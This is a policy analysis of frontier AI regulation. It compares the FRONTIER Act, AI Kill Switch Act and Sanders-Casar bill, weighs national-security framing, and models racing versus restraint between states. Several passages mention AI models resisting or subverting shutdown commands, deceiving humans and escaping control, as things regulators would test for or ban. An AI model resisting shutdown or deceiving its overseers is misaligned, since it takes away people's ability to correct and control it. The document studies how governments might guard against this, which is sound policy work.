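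The election provided a hint about how voters respond to security framing. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, said the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". That message is about winning a race, and voters may react differently to the argument that the country needs protection from AI. But a politician who calls AI a national security issue can't be sure which of the two arguments voters will hear.

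A controlled experiment can separate the effect of a framing from everything else that happens in an election, and one on climate change offers a useful comparison for AI. In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, Myers and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned about 1,100 Americans to read one of three news articles about climate change, which emphasised the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce hopeful reactions. The security article tended to anger people who already doubted climate change, so it may have backfired among them.

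There are good reasons to doubt that the climate findings apply to AI. If they did, calling AI a national security threat would please people who were already worried and annoy the sceptics whom a cross-party campaign most needs to win over. But American opinion on climate was already split by party when Myers and colleagues ran their survey, and some of their readers may have resented hearing a familiar liberal cause in military language. Opinion on AI is much less settled. The experiment also measured emotions after one article, which is weak evidence of how lawmakers would vote on a bill.

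The readers were also not lawmakers. An MP who gets a private briefing from ControlAI, or a senator who sees classified evidence of a cyberattack, may respond to a security argument differently from someone reading a news story at home. The argument could work in private meetings and fail in election advertisements. Campaigners could test this by showing people the same licensing proposal with different justifications, ideally including Republicans who want to beat China.

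## What must a state be able to do to enforce AI safety?

Lawmakers who agree that frontier AI is dangerous still have to write rules that work against a company that doesn't want to follow them. For that, a state needs nine things:

1. a legal definition of what the rules cover
2. knowledge of who is training what
3. tests that it can run or trust
4. a standard for what counts as unsafe
5. the power to stop training or release
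6. penalties that deter
7. skilled staff and money
8. protection of models against theft
9. a legal basis that outlasts one government

A regulator's abilities to test models, set a safety standard and halt releases depend on each other. A regulator that can't test models won't know when to halt a release, and even excellent tests can't settle the question unless a standard defines which results count as a failure.

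### Three bills in Congress

The most detailed American attempt is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits, and would let the commerce secretary halt a model in an emergency. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsors are still revising it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but that the full text had not been released ten days later. The details below come from the July text.

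The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown after an incident. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

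*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on developing advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. The bill had no number when they unveiled it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and it was still in committee after the midterms.

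All three bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then have 56 senators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), four fewer than most bills need. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are revising a competing bill from 2023, drafts of which would make companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models.

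### Saying what the law covers

Lawmakers can define a frontier model by how much computing power was used to train it or by what it can do. A definition based on computing power is easier to enforce, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained.

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue. The heaviest duties apply to "very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI and have more than $5 billion in revenue.

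That threshold will probably become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing power, so a model below the threshold in a few years could be more dangerous than one above it today. Under the bill, officials must consider these efficiency gains but can only raise the threshold, not lower it, a flaw noted in the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

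The Kill Switch Act uses dollar thresholds instead. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Since $100 million buys more computing power every year, the amount of computing power needed to reach the training threshold would rise unless the department changed the definition, which it would have to review annually. The law would not cover a very powerful model if the company that built it never sold access to it.

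Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by ability. Their bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This definition is closer to what people fear, but frontier models already match people on many tasks, and the summary doesn't specify how many count as a broad range. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" characteristics. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans. A judge could reasonably find that existing chatbots have this capacity.

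A law can also cover the right companies but give them duties too vague to enforce. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law whose rules on testing and whistleblowers both depend on the phrase "severe risk". The Institute for Security and Technology criticised the blueprint for leaving that phrase undefined.

Suppose an engineer finds that a model gives beginners real help with one of the ten steps in making a pathogen. Her company decides that this is not a severe risk and skips further tests. She tells a regulator, and the company fires her. To win her case, she has to show that her concern was about a severe risk, and the company argues that help with one step in ten doesn't qualify. If the regulator tries to penalise the company for skipping the tests, the company makes the same argument. A court might settle this years later, but until then the company's interpretation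 applies.

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this by defining catastrophic risk with the same numbers as California's law. It also requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody gets hurt, but doesn't define the term.

The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control is both too broad and too narrow. It covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, so a shopping agent that kept buying the wrong coffee might qualify. But it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", which, as Broadband Breakfast points out, may exclude the attack on Hugging Face. It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers that attack.

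### Knowing who is training what

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not train, release or operate a frontier model without registering with the Commerce Department. It would have to list its offices, main owners and a contact person. The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

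The register would list companies rather than individual training runs. Officials would learn about a particular model from the report its developer published at release, or earlier from the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers must send about every three months. The EU's AI Act requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold. Roll Call reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would make companies submit plans before development begins.

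All of these duties rely on companies to report on themselves. A developer that hid a training run would be breaking the law, but somebody would have to notice. Chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers are well placed to notice, because a frontier training run is hard to hide from its suppliers, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act requires them to report anything. The FRONTIER Act lets members of the public report incidents in confidence, which could help, but it doesn't protect employees who do so from retaliation.

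### Testing the models

A state can test models itself, as Britain's AISI does with companies' consent, or license private organisations to do it. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer couldn't soften the findings first. Officials could order an extra assessment whenever they thought one necessary.

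The developer would still choose and pay its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason not to be too strict. Fear of lawsuits would normally encourage strictness, but the bill makes licensed assessors immune if a model they checked causes a catastrophe. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". A careless assessor could lose its licence, but that might happen only after the disaster.

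The duty to hire an assessor begins a year after the government first licenses an organisation with the capacity to do the work. If the licensing office is slow, or no applicant qualifies, the most powerful developers can carry on without an assessment.

The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private assessors are necessary. Governments usually license private inspectors because there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to set up and more independent, and they could use classified intelligence about weapons. That argument seems right for now, although an assessment from outside government would be valuable if an administration wanted a company it favoured to pass.

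Some of the most important tests don't exist yet. According to the institute, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress towards improving itself. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that CAISI design these measurements with AI developers. CAISI could hardly do this without them, because they employ most of the experts. But whoever designs a benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, so the institute wants the methods published and independently validated, and a public body to make the final decisions.

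### Deciding what is unsafe

The FRONTIER Act tells assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Roughly, a model is acceptable if

B > p × L

where B is the value of the expected benefits, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes a cost-benefit test, but at 1% the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance for a frontier model, so an assessor could defend either passing or failing it.

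The same model would also pass under the formula with a 0.4% chance of disaster, or one in 250, which no nuclear regulator would accept. The estimate of benefits would come largely from the developer, and many of the people who might die in the disaster would get little of the $50 billion.

A narrower standard would be easier to enforce. For example, a regulator could forbid a release if its testers get usable instructions for a pathogen from the model within a hundred hours, or if the model resists a shutdown command in any of a set number of trials. Such rules would miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, but a company would know the requirements in advance, and a court could tell whether it had met them.

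The Kill Switch Act's emergency powers depend on an incident, so it has no standard for models that haven't yet caused one. The agency Sanders and Casar propose would write its own rules and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

### Stopping a model

The most important choice is what happens if the government does nothing. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block them, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this safeguard would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a short extension of the deadline instead. It contrasts OpenAI's blueprint with a proposal Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse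 the release of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can with aircraft.

The Sanders-Casar bill would reverse the default by requiring a company to get final approval before releasing a model to the public. That is much safer if the approving agency is competent. If the agency is slow or badly run, useful models and the safety improvements that came with them would be delayed for years.

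The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's training, release or internal use only if the secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect immediately, without warning if there was no time to give one, and last at most 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to disclose its information and justify the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't get around it by releasing a slightly different model.

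The bill's emergency power is close to ideal because it is fast and temporary, and a court can review the final order. It is far better than the export control that took two Anthropic models offline in June. The bill would also prevent any official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could probably still use another law by giving a different reason, such as foreign access.

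If an assessor finds that a model falls short without posing an imminent risk, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the problem. The bill penalizes ignoring the assessor or denying it access, but it sets no explicit penalty for releasing the model anyway. The department might be able to close this gap with regulations.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could act only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". Companies would have 15 days to report incidents, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage in 15 days. The Kill Switch Act is better on how the government would respond after that. Officials would have to verify that the company had obeyed, inspecting its premises if necessary, and could choose a milder measure than a full shutdown. The department would also have to consider requiring companies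 to be able to slow a system down or move its work to an earlier version, which would matter a great deal to a hospital that relied on the system.

### Penalties and the power to halt

The simplest model of deterrence assumes that a company breaks a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. A fine F deters a violation worth G only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities catch the company and fine it in full.

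Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion faces a maximum fine of 3%, or $1.5 billion, and would gain $0.83 billion by releasing a model a month before its safety tests are complete. The fine deters the company only if the chance of paying the maximum is greater than 0.83 / 1.5, or about 55%. The real chance is likely to be lower, because a regulator has to prove the violation and survive an appeal, and regulators seldom impose the maximum.

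If the regulator can also halt the release after three days, the company earns a tenth as much, $83 million, and a 6% chance of the full fine is enough to deter it. The company can't hide a public release, so the regulator only has to know that the tests are incomplete. Even if the regulator halts only nine in ten such releases, the company's expected gain is about $160 million.

| What the regulator can do | Expected gain from early release | Chance of the full fine needed to deter |
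|---|---|---|
| Fine the company | $0.83 billion | 55% |
| Fine it, and halt nine releases in ten after three days | $0.16 billion | 11% |
| Fine it, and halt every release after three days | $0.083 billion | 6% |
| Block the release before it happens | Nothing | Any chance |

A real company would also worry about lawsuits and its reputation, so these percentages are probably too high. The comparison between the rows is more reliable. Taking away the gain would deter a company far more than any plausible increase in the fine.

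An order to halt needs penalties of its own, and those in the American bills look weak. The company in the illustration earns nearly $28 million a day from its early release. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and up to $20 million under the Kill Switch Act, so the company could pay either fine and still profit. Breaking the FRONTIER Act's ordinary rules costs at most $1 million a day, although prosecutors might find several violations on the same day. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work mainly because a court could enforce them with an injunction and because anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty the Kill Switch Act doesn't include.

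Sanders and Casar propose penalties at the other extreme. People who broke the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them. No company would treat that as a routine business expense. But a prosecutor would hesitate to destroy a firm with thousands of employees because a model might have crossed a vague line, and companies would know that. A fine of several times what the company gained would be easier to use.

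### Paying for people who understand the models

If an experienced researcher costs $500,000 a year with overheads, CAISI's budget of about $10 million would pay for about 20 researchers. AISI's budget is about eight times as large and would pay for about 160. Neither would then have money left for computers or offices. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order for a single day would owe about as much as CAISI's annual budget.

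The American bill lost its proposed funding as it developed. A June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The version Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July doesn't mention CAISI. It gives nearly all the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whose office exists only because of one line in the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill authorises no funding or special hiring powers for this office and lets it charge only very limited fees.

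The under secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, set up the licensing of assessors and build a system for reporting incidents. The commerce secretary would first have to fill the post, and the new under secretary would then have to hire the staff. The LessWrong post predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office". It adds that CAISI had just lost two senior people, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, so moving the work back there would help only if Congress funded it.

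The Institute for Security and Technology considers staff a tighter constraint on government testing than computing power, since testing a model takes far less computing than training one. The best candidates mostly work for the companies that the government wants to test, which pay much more. The government can't avoid hiring them, or the risk that they will go easy on a former or future employer. The usual remedies are to keep people off cases that involve their old company and to make them wait before joining a company they have tested. OpenAI's blueprint recommends bringing experts into government temporarily but doesn't mention either safeguard.

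### Protecting models from theft

A government can stop a model only if it knows who is running it. An order to the developer does not stop someone who has stolen the weights, and the thief can also train the model to drop its safeguards. Weak security can therefore make a regulator's other measures ineffective.

The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights, and lets the under secretary set minimum requirements. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident within 72 hours. OpenAI's blueprint also calls for protection against insiders, who may be a bigger threat than hackers because they already have access. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve its weights after a shutdown order, which helps investigators but doesn't prevent unauthorised access.

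Rules like these should stop criminals and careless employees, but they are much less likely to stop a foreign intelligence service, which can spend years recruiting an engineer or tampering with equipment. A company can't check its staff against classified files and may not know which of its suppliers a hostile state controls, so it needs help from its government's security services.

Stronger security also makes inspection harder, because every outside tester with access to a model is another possible source of leaks. The FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on the premises. Those are sensible precautions, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to prove any wrongdoing by the company.

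Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. The institute notes that a company can't see what happens to a model after that, so it can't report incidents, and no kill switch can shut down the copies. A regulator's only real chance to act on such a model is before publication.

### Surviving a change of government

A government that dislikes a law can often leave it unenforced without repealing it. The FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable to this. Its under secretary would need no Senate confirmation and would work for the commerce secretary, who would decide whether to issue emergency orders. A president who thought the danger was a hoax could keep effective people out of both jobs.

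The bill's one good defence against this is that state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports could sue developers for civil penalties, so enforcement of the ordinary rules wouldn't depend entirely on the federal government. Congress could also give the testers a firmer legal basis. A House Science Committee text (2026) would require the Commerce Department by law to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would make the center harder for a later president to close.

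The July version of the FRONTIER Act, however, could remove existing protections before it supplied new ones. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bar on state laws would take effect without delay, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which also overrides state laws. Trahan's November outline would largely fix the problem by letting states keep any law that protected people better than the federal one.

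### What each measure supplies

In this table, "partly" means a measure provides some of what a state needs but leaves a serious gap. The entries for the Sanders-Casar bill rely on its sponsors' summary and press reports.

| Measure | Definition | Knowledge | Tests | Standard | Power to stop | Penalties | Staff and money | Protection from theft | Lasting legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
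| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | In an emergency | Partly | No | Partly | If passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Partly | No | No | After an incident | Partly | No | No | If passed |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | If passed |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | After release | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |

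The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would work better together than separately. The FRONTIER Act supplies the assessors and a power to act before harm occurs, and the Kill Switch Act makes sure a company is technically able to obey. Even combined, they would leave the government short of staff and money, which Congress could fix more easily than anything else in the table.

### Which functions need national security status?

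Most of these functions are ordinary regulatory work, like what officials already do for drugs and aircraft. An emergency stop doesn't require a security agency either. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and food regulators regularly recall contaminated products. The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency power to the Commerce Department, which would act under a published law with a right of appeal.

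Protection against theft by foreign states requires the security services, because only they have the intelligence and legal powers to find spies. They would also be useful in looking for training runs that a developer had hidden. An ordinary regulator can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command, but judging whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work takes people with access to weapons secrets.

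The security services could help a regulator without replacing it. OpenAI's blueprint suggests that the services lend staff and data to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that most of the necessary clearances and secure channels don't exist yet, and that building them may be harder than gathering the intelligence. A head of government who treated AI as a priority could get them in place much faster than a regulator could, by ordering the agencies to cooperate.

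Funding the office and passing the law also require political attention, and national security status is one way to get it. A well-funded regulator could manage audits of five companies without that attention, but maintaining the pause that Sanders and Casar propose would require the head of government's continuing support.

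## Does a national security framing lead states to restraint or to a race?

The most serious objection to the theory of change is that a head of government who comes to see AI as a matter of national survival may decide to build it faster, not more carefully. If falling behind a rival seems worse than an accident, any safety rule that slows development will seem dangerous to the country.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat AI as a security matter, but they take the risk of a race seriously. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were defeat. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a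 million. Hendrycks and colleagues date this to after Germany's defeat, but by Compton's own account the conversation took place in the summer of 1942, when the Americans feared that Germany was ahead. So a race doesn't always make people reckless. It probably helped that the physicists who set the limit could calculate the risk, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### Why great powers fail to protect humanity

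Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, turned this worry into a general theory of macrosecuritisation, which means treating an issue as a security threat to humanity as a whole. There is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the decision falls to the great powers.

Sears argues that two narratives compete for leaders' attention. In one, humanity needs protection and states should act jointly, while in the other, the nation needs protection from a rival. When the national narrative prevails, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", according to his thesis abstract, reprinted in the posthumous tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He argues that which narrative prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each narrative's supporters have at home, and what leaders themselves believe about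 the threat.

He considered ten attempts to rally states against a danger to humanity, including nuclear winter, the ozone hole and biodiversity loss. He studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue called the danger an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action, but states did too little to reduce it.

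### The bomb and the germ weapons

Scientists warned about atomic weapons before anyone had built one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to the Soviet Union about controlling atomic energy while the three countries were still allies. They refused, and agreed that someone should make sure Bohr wasn't leaking secrets. Governments took the idea more seriously after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons, and in March an American committee proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant.

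Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the American plan on 14 June. He warned of a threat to humanity, telling the commission that it faced a choice between "the quick and the dead". But under his plan the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The plan would also remove the Security Council veto over punishing violations, and the Soviet Union relied on that veto because it expected to lose most votes.

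Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks. Each side was asking the other to take the risk. The United States exploded another atomic bomb in the Pacific on 1 July, during the talks, and Stalin's scientists kept working on their own. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

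Sears's three conditions fit this case well. The balance of power was unstable because both governments knew the American monopoly was temporary. Scientists who wanted international control had less influence than generals and diplomats, and Truman and Stalin seem to have feared each other more than the bomb.

The Biological Weapons Convention went better. Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1968, President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans a whole class of weapons, which is the kind of ban that campaigners against superintelligence want. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections and did little to prevent this.

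The convention also fits Sears's theory poorly, because Nixon's reasons were largely about national security. Germ weapons added little to American power when the arsenal already contained thousands of nuclear warheads, and they offered poorer countries a cheap way to kill millions. A national security framing can therefore lead to restraint if leaders conclude that a technology isn't worth having, but very few leaders have concluded that about AI.

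Hindsight could also bias the coding. Scholars have to judge whether states did enough, and one who knows that the Baruch Plan failed can easily conclude that the national narrative prevailed. In a stricter test, people would classify the speeches without knowing how the talks ended.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations of the failures unconvincing for nuclear weapons and climate change. They look instead at how people think about time, since calling something an existential threat to humanity means claiming that humanity's time could run out. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, is closer to Sears. He argues that the strategic culture of rival powers supplied the intellectual case for nuclear deterrence and obscured the alternative, and that the remedy is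 better relations between those powers.

Sears defended his thesis in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), a month before ChatGPT appeared and a year before the Bletchley summit. His AI case therefore covers only the period when few politicians had heard the warnings. More recently, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 statements about AI from government agencies, scientific and technical bodies, and the media, and found both narratives in tension with each other. Neither has clearly won, whereas one had for atomic energy by the end of 1946.

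### "The United States must win"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the national narrative in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would eventually run a project to build superintelligence, and wrote that "the United States must win". The text mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. It uses the word "existential" seven times, three times to describe a race with China and only once clearly to refer to the danger from AI.

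One critic used Sears's thesis to argue that the essay helps create the race it predicts. Superintelligence may cost so much that only a government that believed its survival was at stake would pay for it. Without that belief, a pause would mostly mean not spending an enormous sum on something dangerous.

The critic also doubted that a country in the lead would use its advantage to slow down. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb effort had failed, and American politicians in the late 1950s worried about a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner also believes that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. If so, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would be tempted to strike first, which gives both sides a reason to stop. Stopping should be easier than it was in 1946, when the United States already had the bomb, because nobody has built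 a superintelligence yet.

Aschenbrenner's defenders replied that he expects a big lead to make an accident less likely. He thinks researchers could learn to make superintelligence safe within months, so a country that raced to a lead of one or two years could then spend an extra six months on safety. Sears's history can't show whether he's right, because that depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe.

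Another reply was that the criticism is partly circular. Sears counts an attempt as a failure only if states don't deal with the threat, so saying that such failures are dangerous adds nothing new. The critic conceded that the point was badly worded. The remaining claim, that national narratives *cause* the failures, rests on a handful of cases.

The most practical reply to the critic was to ask what else campaigners can do but persuade security officials, who may at least have some influence with Republicans, if a worldwide pause and a change of heart among the great powers are both unlikely. The critic proposed ordinary governance, such as technical standards, model tests and legal duties, which don't require anyone to declare an emergency. Laws in Europe and California have since shown that this is possible, but they wouldn't stop a government that had decided to race.

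### Who speaks for humanity?

Framing security around humanity instead of the nation creates its own problems. In 2020 Sears proposed a policy framework called existential security, which would put the survival of humankind ahead of the survival of any state. Hobson and Corry (2023) make three main criticisms of it in *Existential security*.

Humanity has no government to decide what protecting it requires. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" from already powerful countries would decide instead, and could present its own interests as everyone's. They point out that people have often used violence in the name of humanity and civilisation while excluding some groups from both.

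They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. A state that may take emergency measures against anything that could one day end civilisation will always have grounds to do so. They think this reasoning leads to global surveillance, and cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as the most dramatic example.

Finally, they doubt that security policy can change so easily. Its language developed after the Second World War around sovereign states with enemies, and officials who replace "the nation" with "humanity" may still act as they did before.

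These criticisms have some force for AI. A Western coalition that banned superintelligence and enforced the ban with sanctions would claim to protect everyone, but Beijing might well call it containment. China's ambassador to the United Nations complained in 2023 of a developed country that sought "technological hegemony" and built "exclusive small clubs", as Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The worry about mass surveillance is weaker, because a handful of companies build frontier AI and governments can monitor their data centres without monitoring everyone else.

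### Win first, regulate later

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is a race and asks whether cutting safety rules, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", would help a country win it. Supporters of the policy believe that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any risk reduction from oversight, so a government should secure its lead first and regulate afterwards.

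Much of his evidence that companies promote this idea comes from March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google said policy would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

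OpenAI and Google used national security to argue against state regulation. Anthropic fits the pattern less well, because its submission also asked the government to build the capacity to assess any powerful AI system quickly. The documents don't show that the companies changed anyone's mind. Trump had already ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, so companies that wanted to be heard had good reason to answer in those terms. Eighteen months later, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules.

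According to Abiri, the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Against the first, Abiri cites Stanford's figures on American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, the best American model's lead shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to how quickly AI spreads through cheaper training, published models, theft and researchers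 who change jobs.

These figures are old for this field, and gaps in test scores also shrink as the leading models approach full marks. More fundamentally, a short lead might be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. If that made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's speed. Abiri's first step is therefore strong if AI continues to improve at roughly its present pace, but weak if AI research becomes fully automatic, the case that worries security officials most.

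His argument against the second assumption relies heavily on evidence from other industries. Environmental rules didn't destroy carmaking, for example, and reviews of such rules have generally found small effects on competitiveness. He adds that clear rules can attract investment because they reduce uncertainty. That may be true of a duty to publish a safety framework, but it can't be of a long pause, because the purpose of a pause is to slow developers down.

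On the third, he expects deregulation to leave countries open to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda in the near term, and after that to spread the ability to make biological weapons. In the long term, he expects competing states to deploy systems they can't control. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because a rival can exploit a country's exposure to cyberattacks and propaganda without winning any race.

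China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required every service to get a licence in advance. The government dropped that requirement from the final version, apparently to help Chinese companies compete, but it kept the security assessments and the controls on political content, which it considered essential to its own survival. If other governments behave the same way, rules against loss of control will survive a race only in countries whose leaders believe that an uncontrolled AI would threaten *them*.

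### When is fear of an accident enough?

If leaders believed, like Des Browne, that superintelligence would endanger even the state that built it, they would have a self-interested reason to hold back. Whether they did would depend on how likely they thought an accident was and what they expected their rival to do.

Suppose two equal states each choose between restraint and racing to superintelligence. A state scores 0 if the two remain equal, 40 if it comes to dominate the other and −60 if the other comes to dominate it. If either state loses control of its AI, both score −200. Each project that goes ahead has a chance *p* of ending that way. If both race and keep control, each is equally likely to win, so the average score is −10. A state can then expect:

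- racing alone: 40(1 − p) − 200p
- restraint while the rival races: −60(1 − p) − 200p
- both racing: −10(1 − p)² − 200[1 − (1 − p)²]

With a 10% chance of losing control, a state's scores are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −74 |
| **State races** | 16 | −46 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and both score −46, when they could have had 0. With a 20% chance, the table changes:

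| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −88 |
| **State races** | −8 | −78 |

Between about 17% and 26%, a state prefers to match what it expects from its rival, whether that is restraint or a race. Above about 26%, restraint is better even against a rival that races, because a second project would add more danger than it removed.

The scores are invented, and different ones would move the thresholds, but they show why a national security framing could lead to either restraint or a race. If the framing persuades leaders that AI itself is the danger, they will raise their estimate of *p*, which favours restraint. But it could instead persuade them that defeat is as bad as extinction, which would lower the score for defeat from −60 to −200. Racing would then be the better response to a racing rival unless an accident was certain. Two such states could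 still both hold back if they put the chance of an accident above 17%, but only if each was confident that the other would too.

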